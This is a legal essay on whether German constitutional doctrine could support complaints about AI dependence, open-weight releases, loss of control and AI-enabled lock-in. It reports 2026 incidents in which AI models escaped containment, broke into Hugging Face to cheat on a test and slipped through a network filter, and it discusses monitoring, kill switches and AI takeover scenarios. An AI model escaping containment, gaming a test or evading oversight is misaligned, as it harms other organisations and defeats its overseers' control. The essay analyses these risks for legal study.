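The chance that the state will have to order an exit can be 1% in each of these years, as in the gamble model. But an order in the first year would do people very little harm, while the same order ten years later might close many hospitals. By deferring the exit, those who enjoyed ten years of cheap automated services would have shifted a much heavier burden onto the people living after them.

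The court's argument about preparation time fits this model well. The judges called it "neither responsible nor realistic" to let emissions continue unabated and then suddenly demand climate neutrality (para. 120). A country that grows more dependent on AI every year would have too little time to prepare if it had to end that dependence, even though it has no emissions budget to use up.

Precautions also shrink the gap in the model. If half of the services that rely on AI keep a fallback that their staff rehearse, only 30 points need converting, and a three-year exit leaves a gap of 15 points instead of 45. If good planning also doubles the conversion rate, there is no gap. Eifert praises the climate ruling for taking this kind of approach, in which parliament must plan because later freedom is in danger, but the content of the plan remains a political decision. A judge could require planning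 for an AI exit without settling how dangerous AI is.

The government would object that dependence can be undone, since a later parliament could reduce reliance from 60% to zero in twelve years, whereas no parliament can take back emitted CO2. It might compare dependence on AI with the pension level, which parliament can change at any time. But changing a pension takes much less time than training nurses to allocate beds by hand. Whether dependence is reversible therefore depends on how quickly the state would have to act, because twelve years would be long enough to end it but three would not.

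A stronger objection is that nothing in the Basic Law requires Germany to give up AI. Germans depend almost completely on electricity, and no court would call this a burden on future freedom, because the state will never have to abolish electricity. The constitution did require an exit from CO2. Growing reliance on AI would make an exit more painful but no more likely. In the example, the chance of a forced exit within ten years is still 9.6%.

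AI systems' dependence on people might also be depleted, which would come closer to a true budget. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which families of AI systems compete to replicate. Some systems use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, so one would expect the helpful systems to die out.

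They can survive because systems in the same family share trained parameters and data centres, and may therefore all fail together. People then decide which ones to restore. If they favour those that helped them, helping works like insurance against a shared failure. But the advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems were helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. It can also disappear just because the population grows. If people can restart 1,000 systems after a failure, they can restore half of a population of 2,000 but only 1% of a population of 100,000.

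In this model, people could therefore use up their influence over AI even if no disaster happens. Lo and Zhao conclude that the opportunity to set the right incentives may be temporary. If they are right, the survivors of ten risky years would have less influence left than their predecessors had.

But a court would want much more than a model. The paper does not predict when people would lose their influence, and in some of its cases they never lose all of it. For example, if AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, which prevents AI from driving people to extinction. A claimant would need evidence that people are losing influence and that a German law contributes to this loss. She would also have to explain how the loss would lead the state to impose restrictions.

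### The duty to minimise risk

Paragraph 194 of the climate ruling might make it possible to avoid the question of debts and budgets altogether. Under that paragraph, a law may inherently accept the risk that fundamental rights will be significantly impaired. Depending on how serious the consequences are, parliament may then have to design the law so that it "keeps the risk of fundamental rights violations to a minimum". The judges did not mention CO2 in that sentence. If the rule applies independently of a budget, a 1% annual risk might be enough to trigger it.

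The rule comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned the risk of a nuclear accident. A reactor can run safely for thirty years or have an accident in its first week, and people can infer little from one safe year about their obligations in the next. In December 1972, authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor in the town of Kalkar, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The court hearing his appeal thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

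The judges upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. They read this as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the consequences would be. They did not require a specific figure, and they let the executive decide which remaining risk was acceptable because it was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

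In its Kalkar decision, the German Federal Constitutional Court also faced an early argument about future freedom. The appeal court had feared that using breeder reactors on an industrial scale could lead to dangerous constraints and endanger individual freedoms. Critics warned that a country would need something like a police state to guard so much plutonium. The Constitutional Court replied that the reactor was only a prototype. It said that parliament would decide about industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest, and that suitable means of countering the dangers might exist by then.

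The reactor ruling, which concerned a plant that never went into operation, is an awkward precedent for a claimant in an AI case. The judges trusted politicians to deal in time with a risky technology that might burden freedom later. But they also required every branch of the state to try to recognise dangers early, and they said that parliament might have to re-examine its decision if circumstances changed.

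The claimant could answer that a prototype commits nobody to anything, whereas a programme that replaces hospital staff with AI agents does. That is a good answer, but it relies on people coming to depend on the agents, so it would not help someone who objects only to the annual risk.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's CERN order gives some support for letting the rule stand on its own. The court held that even a danger to life or health that can be derived only in theory may exceptionally count as an interference with fundamental rights (para. 12). German law can therefore, in rare cases, treat exposure to a risk as an interference before anyone has been hurt. This weakens the claim that taking a risk is only ever a matter for politicians.

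However, the rule's place in the climate ruling counts against this reading. By paragraph 194, the judges had already established that the Act shifted a burden, and they used the rule only to deal with uncertainty about the burden's size. They did not suggest that risk alone would have produced an advance interference-like effect. In the Kalkar and CERN cases, people mainly feared for their lives, so they could rely on the right to life without any theory about later restrictions.

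A free-standing duty to minimise risk would also be hard to limit. Parliament permits cars knowing that close to 3,000 people a year will die on German roads, and far stricter rules could reduce that number. The court did not want to review every such choice, which may be why it said only that fundamental rights *may* require minimising the risk.

Paragraph 194 is therefore best read as supplementing a burden shift that the claimant has already proved. It adds little in the case of a pure gamble, because the state's duty to protect life already requires precautions against catastrophic harm.

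Paragraph 194 could be much more useful in a case about dependence. A claimant could use ordinary evidence to show that a programme increases reliance on AI and that leaving becomes slower every year. She could not show that the state will ever have to order an exit, but paragraph 194 might help her with that part. This would still extend the ruling, because the judges in 2021 knew that restrictions were coming and were unsure how severe they would be, while here the restrictions might never come. But the judges found a violation without being able to say that unreasonable restrictions would ever occur, so the extension is smaller than it would be for a pure gamble.

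### Which outcomes fit which model

Sudden loss of control over AI is mostly a gamble. If it doesn't happen in a given year, the risk taken that year leaves no burden on people in the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish between AI agents that escape control and a gradual erosion of control. They warn that a state racing for superiority could lose control of its AI and endanger every other state. Someone in Germany who fears a sudden loss of control should rely on the right to life, though German law may have little influence over the danger anyway.

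Gradual, or passive, loss of control fits the dependence model, because each year people lose more of the staff and skills they need to take decisions back, and ending their dependence on AI would take longer. Of all the AI outcomes, this one gives a claimant the best chance of showing that present law makes later restrictions harsher.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a mixed case. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these models make dangerous capabilities more accessible to malicious actors. Suppose each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe. After ten releases, the annual risk from them is 1%, and it stays there even if parliament bans all further releases, because nobody can recall the copies. People then inherit a 9.6% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years. To reduce it, the state might have to search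 private computers or control who can buy powerful chips.

Publishing a model for download is still a gamble, but it leaves a lasting burden and resembles emitting CO2 more closely than anything else in AI policy does. The comparison is imperfect because defences can improve, so a model released in 2026 may pose hardly any danger by 2035, whereas CO2 doesn't become harmless as people get better at dealing with it. The German parliament also can't prevent a company in another country from publishing a model that Germans can download.

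Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Whether somebody seizes power in a particular year is largely a matter of chance, but the means of keeping it build up beforehand, as a government installs surveillance systems and automates its army and administration. The arithmetic of dependence applies quite well here, because the number of soldiers and officials who could still refuse an order falls as this happens. The court's theory is harder to apply, because it concerns restrictions that the Basic Law itself would require, and a dictator would take away people's freedom in breach of the Basic Law.

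If AI systems enforce a treaty forever, later voters lose their choice when the treaty takes effect, whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards. A claimant could therefore challenge Germany's consent to the treaty directly, without relying on any of the three models.

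## Showing that an AI outcome could not be undone

A claimant who relies on any of these outcomes has to convince the judges that nobody could undo it. This was easy in the climate case because the physics of CO2 was settled long before the lawsuit. In an AI case, she would have to prove it with evidence that is mostly less than two years old and concerns systems that change every few months.

### Mere indications

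Paragraph 229 of the climate ruling requires parliament to take account even of "mere indications" that serious or irreversible harm is possible, as long as they are sufficiently reliable. The Federal Constitutional Court also cited the UN's climate convention, under which states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone precautions.

The duty is modest, because parliament can take account of a warning without following it. The court found that the Bundestag had respected the duty (para. 237), even though its law would use up nearly all of the budget the experts had calculated. It also declined to derive from Article 20a a separate duty to investigate the facts (para. 240). A complaint therefore has a chance only if somebody else has already produced reliable warnings and parliament has ignored them in its legislation.

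The judges took the duty from Article 20a and applied it to causal relationships "of environmental relevance", a phrase that would be hard to apply to an AI agent in a payment system. But the precedent they cited was about a technology. It was a 2010 decision upholding strict rules for genetically modified crops, which the state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged. The court reasoned that parliament had to be especially careful because modified plants are very hard to contain once they have spread and science had not settled their long-term effects. That decision mentioned fundamental rights alongside Article 20a, so the duty may have a wider basis than the climate ruling suggests.

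In the crops case, however, the duty helped parliament defend a law it had already passed. The court allowed parliament to restrict farmers before anyone had proved harm, but did not order it to do so. The Bundestag could therefore cite this decision with some confidence if it chose to restrict dangerous AI models on thin evidence, but a claimant who wanted to force it to act would have a harder task.

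Where lives are at risk, she can rely on the court's CERN order, under which the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. That order accepts dangers derived only from theory but rejects isolated warnings, so the judges would probably ask much the same question as under Article 20a, which is whether the indications are reliable enough. She has no comparable rule for a loss of political choice that threatens nobody's life.

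In paragraphs 221 to 223, the court found the IPCC's estimates reliable enough, although they were very imprecise. The IPCC reviews the existing research extensively, puts its estimates through quality assurance and openly states what remains uncertain. Nobody else offered equally reliable figures that were more precise. The complainants thought the estimates too generous and the government thought the margins too wide to support any conclusion, but neither side denied that the estimates reflected current science. An estimate can therefore be wrong by hundreds of gigatonnes and still count as reliable if it was made carefully and its uncertainties were disclosed.

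### Weights that nobody can recall

Irreversibility is easiest to show for the release of a model's weights. Once a developer has published them, anyone can copy, modify and run them. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host, which stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A determined user will still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A company can correct a dangerous flaw for every user if the model runs only on its own servers. Once the weights are released, it can only publish a corrected version, and people may keep using the flawed one.

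A court could accept this today. It follows from how computers copy files, and no forecast about future AI comes into it.

In this respect a release resembles an emission, but it may never harm anyone, while every tonne of CO2 warms the planet a little. A release often does good, because researchers without much money can study the model and find its faults, clinics can process patient records without sending them to another company, and developers can adapt the model to languages that large firms neglect. The release makes the model permanently available, and whether that is dangerous depends on what the model can do.

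The evidence on this varies from model to model. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that they fell short of its threshold for high capability even after it had retrained them for harmful purposes, so a complaint about that release would fail. In the same year, however, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, people should by now be able to download models about as capable as the ones that worried those companies in 2025.

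A court could miss the danger of open-weight models if it judged each release in the usual way. Many experts look at a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Each release may add very little, but the additions can accumulate into a large risk. In the speed-limit case, the court refused to consider single measures and expected complainants to challenge the total, but nobody has calculated a total for open-weight models.

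Suppose a federal ministry funds a powerful model on the condition that the developer publishes the weights, since many people think the public should get what it has paid for. The state would have made the decision itself, and no later government could reverse it. If the tests the ministry required before release showed that the model gives real help with biological weapons, or if it required no tests, the claimant would have a strong argument that the ministry had ignored a possible irreversible harm. She would be relying on the right to life, though, and would still have to explain which restrictions on her own freedom would follow.

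### What the definition of loss of control can prove

Some definitions of loss of control include only outcomes that are irreversible or very hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, limits the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a definition does not show that loss of control will occur.

Other experts define "loss of control" more broadly. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applied the term to any case in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the panel's first brief on a current incident. Such a situation might last only an afternoon, so a claimant cannot count incidents under the UN definition and then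 treat them as irreversible because the stricter definition includes irreversibility.

It also matters who has lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control comes in degrees and is relative, so one group may have lost it while another still has it. For example, a developer may be unable to stop an agent that the owner of the data centre can unplug. For a constitutional complaint, the claimant would have to show that German authorities could not regain control without intolerable harm or expense, even with help from companies and other states. No incident so far has come close to that level of lost control.

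### The incidents of 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such an outcome would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. When the report appeared in February, researchers had seen only partial signs of these conditions, mostly in laboratories. Models that misbehaved usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

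By July, all three conditions had been met outside the laboratory. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OpenAI's models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data.

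The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that people's success in stopping the incident gives no assurance that they will keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. Its preliminary report had already stated, as Rudaw quoted it, that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

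OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing its work in August. The other, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its next model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. After a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

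The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 gave more details in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses training of frontier models", 2026). The agent was supposed to be looking up information, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within fifteen minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company decided never to resume the affected training run, even though the training had already penalised escapes of this kind.

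Both sides could use the pause in court. The claimant would point out that an agent had again done what its developer was trying to prevent, two months after the first escape and despite the new precautions. The government would reply that the monitoring worked, people intervened and nothing irreversible happened. That reply is fair, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. By November, the company had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and no longer gave frontier training runs live internet access.

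The pause shows only that a company could stop systems running on computers it controlled. OpenAI could halt all its systems because it knew where they were running. If an equally capable model were available for download, nobody could order such a halt. Such a model may exist by the summer of 2027 if open models stay less than a year behind closed ones. The two kinds of evidence are therefore stronger together, because the 2026 incidents show that agents sometimes break out and the facts about open weights show that developers will not always be able to switch them off.

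AI capabilities have also improved quickly since February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The UN panel's preliminary report had given a doubling time of four to seven months, according to Business Standard.

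At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Three of the four climate complaints took roughly a year to decide, and the oldest took more than two. If the trend continued and an AI complaint took a year, the evidence filed with it would describe systems with about a tenth of the time horizon of those in use at the ruling. The judges would have to base their decision on a trend, which courts generally dislike doing, or on outdated facts.

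METR's figures greatly weaken one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave for why loss of control was not yet feasible, namely that AI systems could not work alone for long periods. But the figures come largely from software tasks and do not measure the risk of losing control. A model that finishes half of its 27-hour programming jobs may still be easy to switch off.

### The sceptics' case

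Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. Even an extremely capable AI system has only as much power as people give it. They can limit its permissions, monitor what it does and build in circuit breakers, as engineers do with other machines they don't fully trust. They can do this without first making sure that the system has the right goals.

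The July incident fits this view well. Even the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the default interpretation was that the people involved had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Companies often get hacked and then fix the vulnerabilities. The panel's graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions, but this is a hypothesis about why the agents behaved as they did. A sceptic can accept every reported fact and still reject that explanation, or accept the explanation and expect ordinary safeguards to be enough.

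Narayanan and Kapoor also object to probability estimates for AI catastrophe, and this may be the most useful part of their case in court. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster needs either comparable past cases or a well-tested theory. Insurers have counted millions of car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. Nobody has either kind of support for estimating the risk that humans lose control over AI, so an expert who estimates it at 5% is putting a number on a feeling. The 1% in the models of budgets and gambles was invented, and a famous scientist's agreement would not make it evidence.

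This is a very good argument against any claim that needs a probability, but it has less force against a claim that an irreversible loss is *possible*, which is all that paragraph 229 requires. Without past cases or a tested theory, nobody can say that the risk is negligible either. Slow adoption also offers little protection where the danger arises inside the developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's agents, for example, were able to break into another company without any hospital or bank having to adopt them first.

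Still, the sceptics are right that an escape is much less than a permanent loss of control. People regained control in July and September. The claimant needs evidence about a case in which people try everything to regain control and fail, which has never happened.

Experts also disagree about how powerful AI will become and whether anyone will control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three camps. The first expects superintelligent AI to escape control. The second expects whichever country or company builds it first to dominate everyone else, which assumes that the builder can control it. The third expects AI to replace much human work without ending civilisation or overturning the balance of power. Many experts hedge between these positions, but two of the three imply that somebody stays in charge, so a judge could not call loss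 of control the agreed expectation of the field. The second camp's prediction still leads to a different irreversible outcome, political lock-in.

### Two kinds of scientific report

The claimant would probably present the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the AI equivalent of an IPCC report. The table compares it with the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, from which the judges took the global carbon budget.

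| | IPCC special report (2018) | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The parties to the UN climate convention invited it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety initiated the series |
| Review | Experts and governments commented on drafts, and governments approved the summary line by line | Outside experts, nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, companies and civil society groups commented, and the writers decided what to change |
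| Probabilities | Carbon budgets for stated chances of success, with margins of error | An "uncertain likelihood" for loss of control, without a figure |
| Agreement | Scientists accept that total emissions drive warming and disagree about how strongly | Experts disagree about whether severe loss of control is plausible at all |

The two reports have fairly similar mandates, since governments requested both to get a shared account of the science. The AI report's process was also more serious than a sceptical judge might expect. Over 100 experts contributed, Germany nominated a member of the advisory panel, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. Kapoor belonged to the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the government could not easily dismiss the report as the work of one side of the debate.

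Government approval is a more important difference. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which helps in court because the German government had helped approve the summary and could hardly call it unsound afterwards. Critics sometimes complain that this process lets politicians weaken the summaries. No government has approved the AI report in that way, and its disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government involved, or even those of the individual writers. The UN does not review or approve its panel's findings either. This makes the report and the panel more independent, but it also makes it easier for Germany to disagree with them.

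The government could also question whether the two bodies are independent of each other, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the AI report and co-chairs the UN panel. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, he said that AI companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. Taking a clear public position does not make the reports wrong, and climate scientists do it too. But the IPCC does not depend so visibly on one person, and a court would find less independent confirmation in the two reports than their separate titles suggest.

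The most serious weakness in the evidence that an AI outcome could not be undone is the lack of figures. The IPCC could express its uncertainty in gigatonnes, which gave the judges numbers to reason from. The AI report lists the lack of uncertainty estimates as a gap in the evidence, and finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a risk of losing control. The court gives credit for such candour in paragraph 221 of the climate ruling, but a judge cannot calculate anything from it.

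Climate science also once had weaker evidence. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC thought it would probably take scientists another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally from observations. By then, though, physicists had understood for generations why CO2 warms the planet. AI researchers have observed worrying behaviour, but they have no comparable theory of how it develops as systems become more capable.

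### Which claims a court could accept

A German court could already find that nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, since this follows from simple technical facts. It could also find that AI agents have broken out of test environments and acted against their developer's intentions, since the developer itself has reported this. The sceptics can accept both findings without changing their position.

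The court would probably accept that a permanent loss of control is possible, at least for the purpose of requiring the state to consider it, though this question is harder to decide. Two expert bodies with government mandates treat the outcome as a serious possibility, so the warnings have much more support than the isolated ones in the CERN case. Parliament would then have to address the danger if it permitted the most capable agents in essential services, but it could side with Narayanan and Kapoor if it gave good reasons.

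The court could not yet find that such a loss is likely, that it will come by a particular date, or that a given German law raises the risk by a measurable amount. A claim that depends on any of these findings would fail for lack of evidence, even without any legal obstacles. Growing dependence on AI is easier to prove because officials can count the services that have no substitute, but it is not strictly irreversible, since it can be reversed over a period of years.

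The strongest new evidence for the claimant would be an agent that kept running outside its developer's systems for weeks while capable people tried to stop it. Realistic tests could provide some of the same information more safely by measuring how long trained teams take to find and remove an agent from a closed copy of a real network. If the teams took longer with each new generation of models, the judges would have a trend that bears directly on reversibility, unlike METR's time horizons. The sceptics' case would become much stronger if the teams kept succeeding as agents improved.

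Developers could also have to write down their reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A claimant could quote that admission now, because the court's Kalkar decision required nuclear operators to take every precaution that science and technology showed to be necessary. Such documents would later give judges something specific to examine, and a regulator's refusal to accept one would be better evidence than any survey of experts.

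Some of this material may come out in lawsuits elsewhere. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. If those cases get far enough that companies must hand over internal records, German complainants could use whatever becomes public. The Federal Constitutional Court can also invite experts to comment, so it could ask METR or the UN panel how often people have failed to stop an AI system, and how long it took when they succeeded.

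## Foreclosed democratic choices and the right to vote

Parliament can permanently lose choices even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants, so a claimant who fears this doesn't have to prove that agents will escape. The climate judges hinted at another basis for her claim. In paragraph 122 of *Climate Change* (2021), the English version of the ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court writes of freedom that has to be distributed over time and across generations, and cites four decisions from the euro crisis that all concern the right to vote.

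The citation is only a bracketed "see also", and the four decisions come from the court's Second Senate, while the First Senate decided the climate case. The reference alone is therefore weak support for an argument. But the decisions are about what one parliament may do to the next, which is very close to the worry about foreclosed democratic choices.

### How the vote came to protect parliament's powers

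Art. 38(1) of the Basic Law guarantees general, direct, free, equal and secret elections to the Bundestag. Since its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the court has also let voters complain under this article if the Bundestag gives away too much of its power. The court reasons that elections would be worthless if the people elected had nothing left to decide. It bases this right on Art. 20(1) and (2), which make Germany a democracy in which all state authority comes from the people, and on Art. 79(3), which protects that principle from constitutional amendment.

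Five professors and the politician Peter Gauweiler relied on this reading after Germany agreed to help Greece in 2010. The Bundestag had authorised guarantees of €22.4 billion for Greece and €147.6 billion for a temporary fund that would lend to other euro states in trouble. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *2 BvR 987/10* (2011) that voters can defend themselves if there is a clear danger that the powers of the present or a future Bundestag will erode, "legally or de facto", until it can no longer represent the will of the people.

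The Bundestag therefore may not submit to a financial mechanism that could create incalculable burdens without its prior consent. It also may not permanently accept liability for other states' free decisions. Suppose a town council promises to pay whatever debts the neighbouring town runs up. The next council wins its election by promising a school, then finds that the neighbours, whom its voters can't vote out, have already spent the money.

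The complainants still lost. The Bundestag expected that Germany could cope even if it had to pay the full €170 billion, and the judges accepted this although the sum was well over half the yearly federal budget. They would intervene only if parliament manifestly overstepped extreme limits, so that its control of the budget effectively failed for an appreciable time. But they strengthened parliament's position. The law on the temporary fund required the government to try to reach agreement with the budget committee before giving a guarantee, and the court interpreted this to mean that the government had to obtain the committee's consent first, except in emergencies.

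In 2012 the dispute moved to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a permanent fund with €700 billion in capital. One complaint had more than 11,000 complainants. *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, an article in the German Law Journal, describes the result as a "conditional yes" that scholars had widely predicted, although many Germans had hoped the court would stop the fund.

Germany subscribed 1,900,248 of the fund's 7 million shares at €100,000 each, for a total of €190,024,800,000. It would pay in about €22 billion and owe the other €168 billion only if the fund called for the money. The treaty limited each member's liability to the total price of its shares. But if one member failed to pay, the fund would call for more money from the others, and the wording left some doubt about whether the limit applied to those increased calls.

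The Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012) allowed Germany to ratify the treaty on two conditions. Germany had to ensure, in a form binding under international law, that it would not owe more than €190 billion without its representative's agreement. It also had to ensure that the treaty's secrecy rules for the fund's documents and staff would not keep information from the German parliament. The members issued a joint declaration on the liability limit two weeks later. In its final judgment on the fund in 2014, the court upheld Germany's participation and noted that the treaty did not bind the country irrevocably.

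Legal scholars had objected since the Maastricht ruling that this reading of Art. 38 lets any citizen challenge state power in court. The Federal Constitutional Court has kept this reading but limited it. In a 2016 case about a European Central Bank plan to buy government bonds, it said that the right covers only structural changes in how the state is organised, such as those that can occur when Germany transfers powers to the EU. The right does not give voters a general right to have judges review statutes. It also belongs only to people who may vote, so the minors who helped win the climate case probably could not have used it.

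### Majorities that rule for a time

A majority may pass almost any law because it holds power only for a time. People who voted against a law can accept it more easily if they may win the next election and repeal it. The ESM judgment of 2012 describes democracy as oriented towards "fundamental legal reversibility". According to the Federal Constitutional Court, judges must ensure that other majorities can reach a different view later, and that "an irreversible legal prejudice to future generations is avoided". This passage would strongly support a claimant in an AI case.

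The word "legal" is a difficulty because a parliament can lose choices in practice while keeping its legal powers. No law prevents a state that has dismissed its tax officials from hiring new ones, but training them may take years. In 2014 the court repeated that rising public debt narrows a later parliament's choices in practice without violating its powers. The phrase "legally or de facto" in the 2011 judgment shows that practical losses can count too, but apparently only if they leave parliament nearly powerless.

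Elections could also become less useful for correcting mistakes simply because technology changes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, the Bundestag's normal four-year term would contain forty years of new technology, as if Germans who voted in 2025 could not vote again until 2065. That would be a serious loss, but Art. 38 would not help because no parliament would have given any power away.

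### A state that cannot do without its AI systems

Public authorities already use algorithms to allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that these are acts of governing and that people wrongly treat them as mere administration. Writing mainly about the United States, they object that authorities often introduce such systems without a law permitting them to do so. They want the people and their representative institutions to authorise every system that performs public functions.

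If a German statute hands such decisions to AI, a claimant can easily show that the state has transferred something. But the kind of authorisation Mei and Broyde ask for would not solve her problem, because the Bundestag can authorise a transfer that later parliaments cannot reverse.

The government would answer that the Bundestag is still in charge. Suppose AI agents calculate every housing benefit in Germany and no official can do it any more. If a new majority raises the benefit and the agents pay the higher amount the following month, voters have lost nothing, however dependent the authorities have become. For the right to vote, parliament's ability to direct the system matters much more than its ability to do without it.

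Now suppose that only the supplier can change the model, that how it works is a trade secret, and that the contract runs until 2045. The new majority passes its law, the supplier replies that the change will take six years, and nobody in the ministry can judge whether this is true. That looks a lot like the problem in the ESM case, because parliament has started something it can no longer control, and secrecy prevents it from finding out why.

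Parliament could still replace the system, so it again matters how long that would take. Under the dependence model's invented figures, a country could convert 5 percentage points of its essential services a year, or 20 points in one term of the Bundestag. If the supplier's AI model runs more than 20 points of those services, a majority could not finish replacing it before the next election. A court might find this a sensible yardstick, though the euro judgments refer only to an "appreciable" or "considerable" period.

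Dependence can also grow without any decision that a voter could challenge in court. In the ESM case, one complainant objected to TARGET2, the system euro area central banks use to settle payments. He argued that the government should have limited the balances building up in it, because they amounted to liability for other states and were making it harder for Germany to leave the euro. The court rejected this part of his complaint because he had not explained how liability would arise or how large it would be. A general complaint about the growing use of AI in every ministry would probably be rejected for the same reason. The complainant would need to identify a particular law or contract, and a particular choice that parliament can no longer carry out.

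### A government that makes itself permanent

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready but let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime whose officials and soldiers are all AIs copied from one loyal model. The forces of such a regime would not hold back as those in Leipzig did.

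*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) examines how long such an arrangement could last. Regimes tend to change because leaders die, their successors want other things, and later generations reinterpret the founding documents. Digital systems don't age, and error-correcting storage with copies in many places can preserve their goals exactly. If officials disagree about what the founders meant, they can query a stored copy of an AI system that has this information. The paper concludes that institutions built in this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, unless an outside power defeats them. It argues only that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen.

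There are good reasons to doubt even that. The argument assumes that AI systems will reliably pursue the regime's goals, and nobody knows how to guarantee this yet. A dictator would face the same problem as the companies whose agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Restoring the same copy of an AI system for centuries would also leave the regime with AI soldiers untrained on newer weapons, while retraining them might change their loyalties. And the regime would have to stay ahead of every rival, which probably requires either a world government or a very stable agreement among the great powers.

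These objections are much stronger against the claim that a dictatorship could last millions of years than against the claim that it could last forty. A German voter who is 25 when elections stop would be 65 if they resumed forty years later, and a constitutional court has no reason to require a longer loss than that. The first objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because an army of AI systems that disobeys its dictator may not obey anyone else either.

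A claimant's chance to show a transfer of power by the state comes before any seizure of power, when parliament passes the laws that remove the people who might refuse an order. A government that seizes power breaks the constitution, and a court ruling is unlikely to stop it. German civil servants must tell their superiors if they consider an instruction unlawful, and soldiers may not obey an order to commit a crime. A statute that replaced most of them with AI systems, and put nothing in place of these duties, would arguably change how the state is organised. The Federal Constitutional Court said in 2011 that a parliament can overstep the limits of Art. 79(3) long before a totalitarian seizure of power is imminent.

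Her case would be strongest if the Bundestag itself lost a right. The judges count defence policy, like the budget, among the functions reserved for the Bundestag. If automated forces could go into action without its vote, or if a treaty committed them in advance, she could show a transfer of power. If the government merely acquired very obedient machines and the Bundestag kept all its rights, she probably could not show such a transfer, even though most of the danger may arise this way.

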